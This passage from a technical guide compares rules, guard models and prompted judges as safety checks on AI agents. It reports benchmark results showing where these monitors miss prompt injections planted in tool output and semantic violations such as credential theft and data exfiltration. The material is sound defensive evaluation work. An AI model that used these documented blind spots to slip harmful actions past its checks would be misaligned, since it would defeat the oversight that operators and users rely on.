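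Guard models that read a policy at run time avoid both steps. One of them is Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Eisele (2026), in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, a tutorial for developers, explains that each request has three fields. The first describes the product and what it tolerates, the second asks a yes-or-no question about the policy, and the third contains the text to judge. The model answers with one word, and in Eisele's application "yes" means unsafe. The application also reads the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" (*a*) and "no" (*b*), and computes a score:

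score = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The team can keep separate policies for a public help desk and a security laboratory, so that only the laboratory's assistant may help simulate an attack with stolen passwords. Eisele stores both policies in configuration files, where a developer can edit them without changing the program.

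Several other guards accept a policy this way. Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard a set of definitions, criteria and examples, which the model reasons about before it answers. DynaGuard judges text against policies that users write, and PolicyGuard looks for policy violations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a guard that takes a custom policy and can run in a fast mode or a slower reasoning mode. With models like these, a team no longer needs a hand-written rule just because its policy changes often.

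Trained guards are slower than hand-written rules. Shieldstral needs a GPU, and its documentation recommends one policy question per call, so a team with ten questions would make ten calls. Guards that reason before giving a verdict take longer, and their reasoning and verdicts may vary between runs if they choose words at random. Shieldstral's score doesn't vary in this way because it comes directly from the probabilities of two words.

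The wording of the policy can also affect the results of the check. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* warns that Jev may answer a question's literal wording rather than its meaning, and that irrelevant information lowers its accuracy. Artificial Analysis's policy for gpt-oss-safeguard defines a "benign mention" of a sensitive topic so that questions about the history of terrorism can pass. Artificial Analysis wrote different instructions for some other guards, so its scores reflect the wording as well as the models. A team should therefore rerun its saved test messages after any edit to the policy, even a one-sentence edit.

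Thresholds may need adjusting too. Pham and colleagues measured *calibration error*, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A guard that is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time has an error of 35 points. Every public guard they tested had an average error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar input format. PolicyGuard did well on its own benchmark but failed on one made of long agent logs. These results need independent confirmation, since Pham and colleagues were presenting a competing guard, but they are a good reason to retest a threshold whenever the input format changes.

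### Models rented through an interface

A team that rents its main model through a text-only interface can't use an activation probe, but it can still use trained classifiers, guard models and prompted judges, which all take text as input. The interface therefore doesn't explain why the team has only rules.

The team can also run its own small open model and train a classifier on that model's embeddings. *Reflex-Guard* does this, and computing the embedding takes 35 of its roughly 38 ms of processing. However, an embedding represents the text, not the main model's internal state while writing it. This limitation matters more for detecting lies than for recognising harmful content.

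### Ownership, labels and compliance

Organisational reasons may matter as much as technical ones, although there is little published evidence about them. A rule file fits easily into the way software teams work, where an engineer proposes a change, a colleague approves it, and the repository records who did what. Gadget's *ASAGO turns AI rules into safeguards* reports Red Hat's view that compliance officers need risk assessments and evidence they can verify, while platform engineers need configuration they can maintain with their usual tools. A rule file or a written policy for a guard model can serve both groups, but only the rule file lets them trace a disputed verdict to a particular line.

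Training a classifier requires labelled examples, and often nobody has the job of labelling them. Engineers may have access to the messages but no authority to decide whether a promised refund violates company policy. Lawyers who have that authority may not have the time, since labelling 1,000 messages at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. Privacy rules may also prevent either group from reading users' conversations.

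Labelling also exposes disagreements that a rule can hide. Two managers may both approve a ban on medical advice, then disagree about whether a question on sunscreen violates it. A word list would classify the question without either manager noticing that they disagree.

A visible rule can satisfy a compliance review without showing that harm has fallen. A reviewer can see that the rule exists, that the application runs it, and that it blocked 4,000 messages last month. But most of those messages may have been acceptable, and people with harmful aims may have reworded their requests to get through. To estimate the rule's effect, the team needs to label samples of both blocked and allowed messages and, where possible, compare losses or complaints before and after the rule was introduced. Red Hat's ASAGO project plans to link each policy clause to tests and live controls. This would make it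 easier to find the control that enforces a policy, but that control could still miss most violations.

### Reasons that outlast the first version

A rule remains the right choice when its condition is exact and the code has every fact it needs, as with the daily cap on transfers. It gives repeatable verdicts and a reason that an auditor can check, while a model would add delay and new errors. In an emergency, such as when a team finds a malicious link in its logs, the team can use a rule to block the link immediately and then decide whether the wider problem needs a trained check. Text patterns may also be justified when a check must finish in about a millisecond, but a few more milliseconds make a small trained classifier possible.

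A lack of labels explains why a first version uses rules, but it is a weaker reason to keep them once the application has users and someone reviews a sample of their messages. Frequent policy changes and a lack of access to the model's activations don't justify keeping rules, because a team can use a guard model that takes both the policy and the text as input. If a rule meant to judge meaning is still in place a year later because it was quick to write or satisfied a reviewer, the team should label a few hundred messages to find out what it misses.

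## Deciding which checks a rule can make

A team can often tell from a policy's wording whether code can apply it exactly. The team has to ask which facts the policy depends on, whether code can get them before the action runs, and whether any of them requires interpretation. For example, code can exactly enforce two of Ray's three policies for an email and payments assistant, but it can enforce the other only in part.

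### A counter and a flag

To apply the daily transfer cap when the agent proposes to send an amount *v* to recipient *k* on day *w*, Ray's gate tests whether

spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*

where *c* is the cap and spent(*k*, *w*) is the running total for that recipient and day. The code adds *v* to the total only if it allows the transfer. Nothing needs resetting at midnight, because a new date makes a new pair, and its total starts at zero.

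The policy on revoked access needs even less memory. The code stores a flag that starts as "off" and turns it on when the user revokes access. From then on, it blocks anything the agent tries to send. This invented example uses a cap of $500:

| Event | Stored state before | Verdict | Stored state after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: transfer(roofer, 100) | Monday total $0 | Allow | Monday total $100 |
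| Monday: transfer(roofer, 480) | Monday total $100 | Block | Monday total $100 |
| Monday: transfer(roofer, 400) | Monday total $100 | Allow | Monday total $500 |
| Tuesday: transfer(roofer, 480) | Tuesday total $0 | Allow | Tuesday total $480 |
| Tuesday: user revokes access | Flag off | – | Flag on |
| Tuesday: send_email(Dana, receipt) | Flag on | Block | Flag on |

Both rules are exact, but only for the policy as the programmer wrote it. If the roofer has two bank accounts and the code identifies recipients by account number, the roofer can receive $1,000 a day. The code must also reject negative amounts, since a transfer of −$400 would make room under the cap. If the agent can propose two transfers at once, the code must check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, both transfers could be checked against the same old total and pass. Someone must also decide whether "send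 nothing" covers money as well as email.

### Where the email policy needs judgement

The difficult part of the email policy is recognising personal information in a message to someone outside the approved list. A text pattern can find a bank account number in a standard format, but it would miss "Her scan is on Thursday, same ward as last time", which has no fixed format but reveals a person's medical treatment. It might also mistake an order number for a phone number. A language model can use the context in both cases, but it will sometimes be wrong.

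Ray treats "contains personal information" as a yes-or-no answer that the gate gets from outside. If that answer were always right, the gate could enforce the email policy as exactly as it enforces the cap. The errors therefore all come from one judgement, so the team knows what to measure. The team can also limit the effect of these errors by checking the approved list first. Suppose 95% of emails go to approved recipients and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable emails it checks. It checks only the other 5%, so it would wrongly stop at most 0.5% of all emails.

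### What a gate can enforce before an irreversible action

Ray also proves a general result about when a gate can enforce a policy exactly, blocking every violation without ever interfering with a compliant sequence of actions. This is possible only if every violation becomes impossible to repair at some particular action. The gate's stored data and tests must also be enough to identify that action when the agent proposes it. When both conditions hold, the gate tracks the state and blocks exactly those actions that would break the policy.

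The cap meets both conditions. A transfer that takes the total to $580 breaks the policy immediately, and the code can calculate that total beforehand. The policy "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" is different because the confirmation comes after the payment. If the gate allows the payment, the money is gone even if no confirmation follows. If the gate blocks it, it may stop a payment that the agent was about to confirm. Neither better software nor replacing the payment with another action can solve this.

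A team with such a policy has to change either the policy or the way payments work. It could require the confirmation before the payment, so that the policy becomes a check for an existing confirmation. If delayed payments are acceptable, it could instead hold each payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives.

A typing error could leave a team's rules unable to block anything, so a tool that checks for this before launch would be useful. Ray proves that no program can always make this check if the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up and that rules can test for zero. The check is always possible in a more limited language, where totals only rise, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's record stays separate. That language can still express spending caps, quotas and revocation.

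### Why the same information gives the same limit

Ray's limit on misses and false blocks applies to any check that needs judgement. A small invented example shows where the limit comes from.

Suppose a check on emails to unapproved recipients receives only one fact about each email, whether the body contains a long number. Long numbers appear in 70% of the violating emails and 10% of the acceptable ones. If the check blocks every email with a long number, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 10% of acceptable emails. To halve its misses to 15%, it must also block a random half of the emails without a long number, and it then blocks 55% of acceptable emails. Even a very large model could do no better, because it would receive the same input for every email without a long number.

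The best strategy is to rank the possible inputs by their *likelihood ratio*:

ratio = P(input | violation) / P(input | acceptable)

Here the ratio is 0.7/0.1 = 7 for emails with a long number and 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for the others. The check blocks the inputs with the highest ratios first and continues until misses fall to the level the team will tolerate. If it needs to block only some of the inputs with the same ratio, it chooses among them at random. No other method using the same input has a lower false-block rate at that miss rate. This is Ray's result, which applies a theorem about statistical tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933.

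Giving the check the whole email usually allows a better trade-off, because different wordings have different ratios. Nobody knows those ratios, so a programmer who writes a word list is guessing at them, while a trained classifier estimates them from examples. A trained component can therefore beat a rule by making better use of the same text. It can also do so by receiving something the rule doesn't, such as the earlier conversation. But if a violation and an acceptable item give it exactly the same input, it can't tell them apart, however much it is trained.

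Ray tested the value of extra information with 123 pairs of tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders try to manipulate agents through text the agents read. The two calls in each pair had identical text, but the instruction behind one came from the user and the instruction behind the other came from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge that received only the call would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

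Ray then gave three language models the instruction and its source. The seven-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs, for a score of 0.967. A three-billion-parameter model scored 0.561 because it gave both calls the same rating in 108 pairs, and a half-billion-parameter model did so in every pair. Knowing the source made the task possible, but only the largest model did it well. A rule could separate every pair if the application reliably recorded which text had led to each call. That is hard because the agent's model reads the user's request and the tool's output together.

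### AgentTrust's comparison of rules and judges

Chenglin Yang, an independent researcher, published papers on a system called AgentTrust in May and June 2026. The system checks each of an agent's actions before it runs and can allow it, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a person for review. The June paper divides dangerous actions into two kinds, a distinction that is useful for other systems too.

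A *lexical violation*, such as a command that deletes everything on a disk or a request to make private cloud storage public, can be recognized by a fixed feature of its text. A *semantic violation* looks like an acceptable action but differs in its intent, destination or meaning. An engineer repairing a service may run "kubectl get secret" to retrieve a stored password, and a thief may run the same command to steal it. An agent may use the company's approved storage to upload a finished program or to smuggle out customer data.

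Yang argues that rules can handle lexical violations but not semantic ones, however many rules someone writes. To test this, Yang used 189 realistic actions in eight categories. A second person had labelled the actions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels had an agreement score of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AgentTrust already had 170 rules. Yang used separate development examples to write an additional pack for cloud services and automated software builds, then tested the rules and five prompted judges on the 189 actions.

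| Check | Correct verdicts | Dangerous actions allowed to run | Acceptable actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 rules | 48.1% | 52.9% | 22.4% |
| 170 rules and the added pack | 56.1% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 5.7% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 4.6% | 1.7% |

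A verdict counts as correct only if it matches the label exactly, so a warning counts as wrong when the label is "block". The last column includes warnings and requests for review as well as blocks, so it is broader than a false-block rate. Yang reports that no judge blocked an acceptable action.

The strongest judges did far better than the rules. The paper's summary puts four judges between 83.6% and 85.2%, but its results table has only three in that range, with Haiku well below. The results by category are the main evidence for Yang's argument:

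| Category | Yang's label | 170 rules | With added pack | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and persistence | Lexical | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Files and configuration | Mixed | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud accounts and credentials | Mixed | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Outgoing network traffic | Semantic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Automated builds and infrastructure | Semantic | 36% | 48% | 96% |
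| Software packages | Semantic | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring and hard acceptable cases | Semantic | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | Semantic | 29% | 29% | 86% |

In the last three categories, the added rules changed nothing.

Rules did much better on 630 actions that AgentTrust had handled before. According to the May version of *AgentTrust*, Yang added rules after seeing which of these actions the system got wrong. In the June tests, the rules were right on 95.4% of them, while the best judge working alone was right on 91.0%.

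Using both gave the best result on this set. Yang let the judge make a rule's verdict more severe, but only when the judge's stated confidence passed a threshold. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, accuracy rose to 98.3%. The share of dangerous actions that could run fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, and the share of acceptable actions flagged stayed at 2.1%. The threshold seems important. An earlier combination in the May paper, which used DeepSeek and had no threshold, was right on only 90.5% of the same actions and flagged 4.8% of the acceptable ones.

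The 98.3% is probably too high. Yang set the thresholds by hand and reported the best combination of judge and threshold for this set, so part of the gain may come from choosing that combination after seeing the results. The design also depends on good rules. On the 189 new actions, the design was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 85% for the judge alone, because the judge could not cancel a rule's false alarm.

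### Whether this proves a structural limit

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Yang's claim that the boundary between lexical and semantic violations is "structural", meaning that more work on rules can't move it.

Yang's categories divide less neatly than the argument requires. *AgentTrust* labels five of them semantic, and the added rules improved two of these by 12 and 13 percentage points. Scores in the other three didn't change, but those categories are small. The eight categories average about 24 actions each (189 in total), so one more correct verdict would typically raise a category's score by about four points. Overall accuracy also understates what the new rules achieved, since they cut the share of dangerous actions allowed to run from 52.9% to 33.3% without flagging a larger share of acceptable ones.

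The paper also reports that even a rule set tuned as hard as possible to the data was right only 47.6% of the time. This tells us little about what a determined engineer could do, because the set, as the paper explains elsewhere, consists of AgentTrust's four special rules for invented web addresses such as "evil.com", and the tested actions don't use those addresses.

The argument from identical commands has a deeper problem, which is that Ray's result applies to language models as well as text patterns. Neither a text pattern nor a language model judge can separate an engineer's "kubectl get secret" from a thief's if it receives only those words. Claude Opus 4.8 got every action in the cloud credentials category right, so the dangerous and acceptable actions must have differed in something it received, perhaps the wording, the destination or some context.

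A rule might also have been able to use some of that information. In the May version of *AgentTrust*, the judge's prompt has fields for a plain-language description of the action and for its context, while the text patterns search the command itself. If the June tests worked the same way, the judge had more information than the rules did.

Richer rules could also handle some of Yang's examples. One is a database query that copies a whole table to an outside server, which Yang points out can take many forms, so blocking one phrase isn't enough. That is a good argument against text patterns, but an administrator could stop several of those forms at once by removing the agent's permission to export data. Code could also check the name of each software package against an approved list, and restrict the agent's uploads to one folder within the approved storage.

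AgentTrust already has rules that read an agent's history. Seven of them look for dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret file, encoding it and then sending it out. The May paper reports that turning these rules off changed none of its results, because its tests clear the history before each action and so the rules never had a sequence to examine. The June paper's tests of the rules also clear the history each time. The May paper also shows how much preparation can help a rule. AgentTrust rewrites disguised commands in plain form before it searches them, and without this step the share of dangerous actions allowed to run on the 630-action set rose from 6.4% to 15.7%.

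Yang also worked alone, designing AgentTrust, writing the rules meant to represent the opposing view at its strongest, and reporting that they failed. The actions came from collections built for testing, and live traffic would have a different mix. A fairer test would ask an independent team of engineers to write the best rules they could, using the same fields as the judge, plus the action history and a list of approved destinations.

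Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. The rules with the added pack got 106 of the 189 actions right, while the three best judges got between 158 and 161. Yang wrote the extra rules by hand, whereas the judges needed a prompt. This is good evidence that text patterns are a poor way to recognise semantic violations. Code might still catch them if it had better information. The results also don't show how well a trained classifier would do, because Yang tested only prompted judges.

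### Sorting a list of policies

Teams may be using models to judge policies that code could enforce. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the requirements in three benchmarks for agents with a fixed set of tools. Code could enforce 74% of them, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the details of a tool call. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents violated the ones code could enforce in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code removed those violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

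A team can't assume that 74% of its own list is enforceable, because the three benchmarks state their requirements unusually precisely. Of 80 agent benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no safety or security requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals such as refusing anything "unsafe". Company policies may be just as vague.

The following steps sort a policy into one of three groups: exact rule, rule plus judgement, or judgement only.

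1. Rewrite the policy as a condition that a check can test just before an action, in the form "block this if that is true". If the violation depends on a later event, change the order of events, for example by requiring confirmation before payment.
2. List every fact in the condition and where the code would get it, such as the tool call, a database, a stored total or a clock. Don't rely on a source that the agent can change.
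3. Mark a fact as exact if a field or a lookup settles it. Mark it as a judgement if two careful people could read the same record and disagree.
4. If every fact is exact, write a rule. If only some are, run the exact tests first and send the undecided items to a judge or classifier. If none are, use judgement alone.
5. For each judgement, try to think of an acceptable action and a violation that would give the check the same input. If there is such a pair, supply the missing fact, remove the agent's permission or ask a person to decide.

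Here are the results for six policies:

| Policy | What code can check | What needs judgement | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $50 need approval | Amount and approval record | Nothing | Exact rule |
| Don't cancel a booking once any of its flights has been flown | Flight records | Nothing | Exact rule |
| Don't email personal information to unapproved recipients | Approved list | Whether the body contains personal information | Rule plus judgement |
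| Retrieve stored passwords only to repair a fault | Whether a fault report is open | Whether the repair requires this password | Rule plus judgement |
| Say that a payment went through only if it did | Bank ledger | Which payment the sentence refers to | Rule plus judgement |
| Don't fulfil unsafe requests | Nothing yet | What the user wants and whether it is unsafe | Judgement only |

The refund policy is exact, but an agent could get around it by splitting a $90 refund into two refunds of $45. To prevent that, the code needs a running total for each order, like the one for the transfer cap. The flight policy comes from a benchmark. Hong and colleagues report that the airline's agent in this benchmark can wrongly cancel a flight that has already been flown. The agent had the rule only in its prompt. Code that looks up the flight would prevent the mistake whatever the passenger told the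 agent.

The password policy shows why the last step is useful. The engineer and the thief run the same command, so a check on the command alone can't distinguish them. Requiring an open fault report stops anyone without one. A judge can then read the report and decide whether the fault, such as a broken printer, justifies retrieving the payroll password.

For the payment policy, code can compare a recipient and an amount with the ledger, but extracting them from the assistant's sentence first requires judgement. A team can avoid that step by having the application write the sentence from the ledger entry. This works for standard messages such as receipts, but not for a long answer that mentions a payment in passing.

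The policy on unsafe requests isn't ready for any kind of check, because nobody has said what "unsafe" means. Once the policy's owner lists what it covers, some items may be exact enough for a rule to check, such as a ban on payments to certain accounts. The rest will need a judge or a trained classifier, and the team can use the list in the judge's prompt or to label examples for the classifier.

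Sometimes a team can replace a judgement with a stricter rule. For the email policy, the rule could hold every message to an unapproved recipient until the user approves it. The code would need only the approved list and the user's answer. The user will barely notice the interruption if the assistant sends three such emails a week, but at 300 a day, they may start approving emails without reading them. A judge that picks out the few worth reading is then the better choice.

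## Measuring what rules and trained guards miss on new inputs

A check usually does best on inputs like the ones its builder worked with. AgentTrust's rules, for instance, were right about half as often on new actions as on the ones its author had studied. Trained guards can also fail on new inputs, and a team that tests them only on inputs like their training data won't discover those failures.

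### Building the test

The following procedure works for rules, prompted judges and trained classifiers.

1. List the violation classes from the policy before running the check. For a shop's assistant, they might be insults, threats, requests for another customer's data and false refund claims. If the team waits and sorts the check's mistakes afterward, it may leave out a class that nobody thought to look for.
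2. Collect violations in each class and write *hard negatives*, acceptable items that closely resemble them. "What address is on Dana's order?" could go with "What address is on my order?"
3. Have two people label the items separately, and discuss the ones they disagree about.
4. Split the items in several ways. Hold out some random rows, and in separate runs hold out a whole class, a whole language, the most recent months and a whole *interface*, meaning the form in which items arrive, such as single messages or logs of an agent's tool calls. Keep paraphrases and translations of an item on the same side of the split.
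5. Settle the rules, prompt and threshold without looking at the held-out items, then run the check on them once.
6. Report the miss rate and false-block rate for each class, with the number of items and an interval for each rate.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed a similar plan in *POLY-GUARD*. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in fields such as finance, education and social media. For each rule, they used language models to generate requests that broke it and acceptable requests on the same topic, producing more than 100,000 items in total. A team can do the same with a single policy, but a person should check the results, because a request generated as "acceptable" may still break the rule.

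Public test items can save time, but their labels follow other people's policies. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes a family of guard models from Alibaba, combined many public collections, relabelled them under one policy, and removed inconsistent items, about 10% of the data. Some labels changed between safe and unsafe. A team that borrows public items should relabel them too, or it may count a difference in policy as an error by the check.

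### How a random split hides a failure

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled violations: 500 insults, 300 threats and 200 requests for another customer's data. It trains a classifier on a random 800 and tests it on the other 200. It then trains three more classifiers, each with a different class left out, and tests each one on its missing class. The figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

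| Class | Misses with a random split | Misses when training left out this class |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 5 of 100: 5% (2–11%) | 100 of 500: 20% (17–24%) |
| Threats | 3 of 60: 5% (2–14%) | 60 of 300: 20% (16–25%) |
| Requests for another customer's data | 4 of 40: 10% (4–23%) | 150 of 200: 75% (69–80%) |
| All violations | 12 of 200: 6% (3–10%) | – |

If the team used only the random split, it would report a miss rate of 6%. But the classifier in that test had trained on 160 requests for customers' data, so the test measured how well it recognised more requests of the same kind. Insults and threats share some vocabulary, so training on one helps with the other, but a polite request for Dana's address resembles neither. If users start breaking the policy in a way nobody has labelled, the classifier may miss most of those messages, as it did here.

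To test a rule in the same way, the team has to hide the held-out class from the person writing the rule. If a guard reads a policy at run time, the team can test it once with the new class described in the policy, to measure whether it can apply a new instruction, and once without that description, to measure whether it can catch something the policy's author forgot.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples. If a check misses a share *p* of *n* violations, the limits are

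( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. A perfect result on a small class is weak evidence. If the check misses none of 20 violations, the true miss rate could still be as high as 16%, and with 100 violations it could be almost 4%. The formula also treats every item as independent, so ten rewordings of one request make the interval look narrower than it should be.

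Comparing two checks takes more data. Ray ran 23 judges on the same 132 items and found that reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUROC would take between about 270 and 2,000 items, depending on the judge. Ray's method for choosing a threshold that keeps misses to 5% needs at least 19 violations, because with fewer, the only threshold that qualifies is one that blocks everything. Ray had 35 violations but used half at a time to set the threshold, fewer than the 19 needed, so all 23 judges blocked everything.

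### Testing a word list for both errors

A word list matches spelling, so it can block innocent messages and miss violations at the same time. This invented example applies a list containing "kill" and "shoot" to a policy against threats:

| Message | Under the policy | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a stuck print job? | Acceptable | Blocks |
| Where can I shoot the sunset with an old camera? | Acceptable | Blocks |
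| I'm going to kill you. | Violation | Blocks |
| You won't live to see Friday. | Violation | Lets through |
| Je vais te tuer. ("I'm going to kill you.") | Violation | Lets through |
| Comment tuer le temps à l'aéroport ? ("How can I kill time at the airport?") | Acceptable | Lets through |

Adding the French word "tuer" to the list would catch the French threat but also block the question about the airport, the same mistake the list makes in English. If the code also matches parts of words, the list will block "skill".

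Kang and colleagues describe two test sets for this kind of over-blocking, XSTest and OKTest, which place alarming words in harmless contexts. People label the examples by hand, so such sets usually contain only a few hundred. That is enough to detect a list that blocks every use of "kill", but a photography shop can't use it to estimate how many of its own customers blocking "shoot" would affect.

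The shop could check its list by searching a month of logged messages for each listed word and labelling 50 matches per word. If 48 of the 50 messages containing "shoot" are about cameras, listing "shoot" does more harm than good. This search misses violations that contain no listed word, so the shop also needs a labelled random sample of the messages the list let through, or violations written by people who haven't seen the list.

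Where the team can lawfully group messages by dialect, it should have speakers of each dialect label them and report false-block rates separately. A word that is an insult in one community may be a friendly greeting in another, and an overall rate can hide that one group's messages account for most of the false blocks. Pham and colleagues warn that trained guards, too, may treat people unfairly if their language differs from the training data.

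Trained guards can also perform worse in other languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that early tests found weaker safety performance in several language families, including Slavic and Uralic, but it gives no figures for those tests. In response, the developers machine-translated a labelled collection into many languages, had another model judge the translations, and dropped any whose label had changed.

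A team can build a first multilingual test the same way, but the test may be too easy. Machine translations tend to be tidier than what people type, with less slang and less mixing of languages. Dropping every item whose label changed may also remove the items that are hardest to judge in the new language. A few hundred messages written by native speakers would be a better test.

### Llama Guard on agent violations

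In Ray's tests on 60 agent actions, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the acceptable actions. Ray then tested it on instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark: 35 that an attacker would plant in text an agent reads, and 97 ordinary user requests. It flagged 54% of the planted instructions and 10% of the user requests. Its miss rate rose from 15% to 46%, while its false-block rate stayed nearly the same.

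Ray attributes the difference to the guard's training. Its developers trained it to recognise harmful content, but a planted instruction to send someone a payment may contain no harmful text.

These tests are too small to measure the drop precisely. With 35 planted instructions, the confidence interval around 54% runs from 38% to 70%. If about half of the 60 actions were violations, the interval around 85% would run from roughly 70% to 95%.

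Some misses may also occur because the guard lacks information. Ray counted every planted instruction as a violation because of its source, but gave the guard only the text. Several of these instructions look harmless on their own, and models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with Ray's labels. A team that finds a high miss rate should therefore read the missed instructions before retraining. If a person given the same text would also allow them, the check needs more information.

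A test on stored items also doesn't show what an agent does after a block. Ray ran an agent 949 times without a check and 949 times with a judge, a small language model that could block the agent's tool calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4. However, the judge blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In one group of office tasks, no attack succeeded even without the judge, but the judge blocked 85% of the calls.

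In a separate comparison of 389 matched cases, five attacks succeeded only when the judge was on, because a block had led the agent into a different attack. Someone testing a check on an agent should therefore run the same tasks with and without it, and report completed tasks as well as blocked attacks.

### Reading Poly-Guard's results by regulation

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards on requests that would violate the EU's AI Act or its data protection law, the GDPR. They based some of the GDPR requests on real court cases, including cases where the court found no violation. The AI Act requests drew partly on answers from an online tool that asks organisations about their AI systems and determines which rules apply. These tests are hard for a guard trained on violence and hate, since a request may be illegal only because someone did not consent.

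The results are easy to misread because the main table gives each guard's F1 and its *recall*, the share of violations it flags, but not the share of acceptable items it flags. On a test where half the items are violations, F1 depends on both:

F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R* + *F*)

Here *R* is recall and *F* is the share of acceptable items flagged. A guard that flags everything has *R* = *F* = 1 and an F1 of 0.667. One that flags a random half of the items has an F1 of 0.5. An F1 near 0.5 or even 0.67 may therefore mean the guard cannot tell violations from acceptable items.

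Llama Guard 3 1B, a small version of Meta's guard, flagged acceptable items about as often as violations (45.2% and 44.3%) when Kang and colleagues tested it on items based on the rules of the social network X. Its F1 on the group of platforms that includes X was 0.467, almost the same as the 0.468 that a program flagging 44% of messages at random would score. This failure is easy to miss because the guard's F1 was between 0.46 and 0.52 in every field tested, which can look like steady, moderate performance.

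Kang and colleagues note that this model has a higher average F1 than the larger Llama Guard 3 8B, 0.485 against 0.423, and take this as evidence that larger guards aren't always better. That may be true in general, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. On the X items, the larger model flagged 53.5% of the violations and only 7.3% of the acceptable items, so it could be useful there, unlike the smaller model.

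The table gives the results by regulation for six guards. The last column is an estimate from the formula, rounded to the nearest five points. The estimate assumes that half of the GDPR items are violations, the same share as in the whole benchmark. The estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over many risk categories. The method is too unreliable to use for guards that flag few violations.

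| Guard | AI Act: F1 | AI Act: violations flagged | GDPR: F1 | GDPR: violations flagged | GDPR: acceptable items flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.478 | 53.4% | 0.644 | 60.2% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.504 | 51.9% | 0.509 | 52.9% | 55% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.053 | 3.8% | 0.060 | 3.4% | – |
| WildGuard | 0.566 | 72.7% | 0.664 | 90.2% | 80% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 0.640 | 71.5% | 0.817 | 84.9% | 25% |
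| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.679 | 79.3% | 0.782 | 87.8% | 35% |

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged more GDPR violations than any other guard, but apparently only because it flagged nearly everything. MD-Judge 2 caught almost as many with far fewer false alarms. On the AI Act items, only IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had a higher F1 than flagging every item would get on a balanced test, and its lead was about one point.

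The Llama Guard rows also show that upgrading without a new test is risky. Across 23 categories of content on Instagram, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. On GDPR requests, however, the share of violations flagged fell from 60.2% with version 2 to 3.4% with version 4.

Averages within a single field can hide large differences too. On the Instagram items, the 19 guards had an average F1 of 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on impersonation. A team worried about impersonation would learn little from a guard's overall Instagram score.

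Kang and colleagues generated the test requests with language models, so real traffic may be easier or harder. They took most of the policies from Western institutions and global platforms, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a guard applies rules from elsewhere. People trying to evade a guard can also raise its miss rate well above the rate measured in an ordinary test.

### The same violation in another format

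A guard may recognise a request to leak customer data in a chat message and miss the same leak in an agent's log. Pham and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on three benchmarks. ATBench contains long logs of agents at work. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench ask whether behaviour complies with a policy supplied with each item. The table shows F1:

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
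|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.073 | 0.595 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.567 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 0.071 | 0.876 | 0.720 |
| AgentDoG 4B, built for agent logs | 0.711 | 0.606 | 0.659 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.749 |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 0.665 | 0.818 | 0.769 |

A guard's score on a familiar input format may predict little about its score on a new one. Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 0.852 on WildGuardTest, a benchmark of ordinary prompts, but only 0.098 on agent logs. UniGuard, which Pham and colleagues trained from Qwen3Guard, scores almost the same as Qwen3Guard on ordinary prompts.

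UniGuard's training data already included synthetic agent logs, so ATBench tested it only on a new kind of log. Pham and colleagues claim better transfer between the formats they studied, but not to new subjects, tools or policies. Their main results give F1 without separate miss and false-block rates, so the earlier warning applies. If half the items in ATBench are violations, a program that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.667, about the same as UniGuard and GPT-5.2. The two models' scores alone don't show that either can separate safe logs from unsafe ones.

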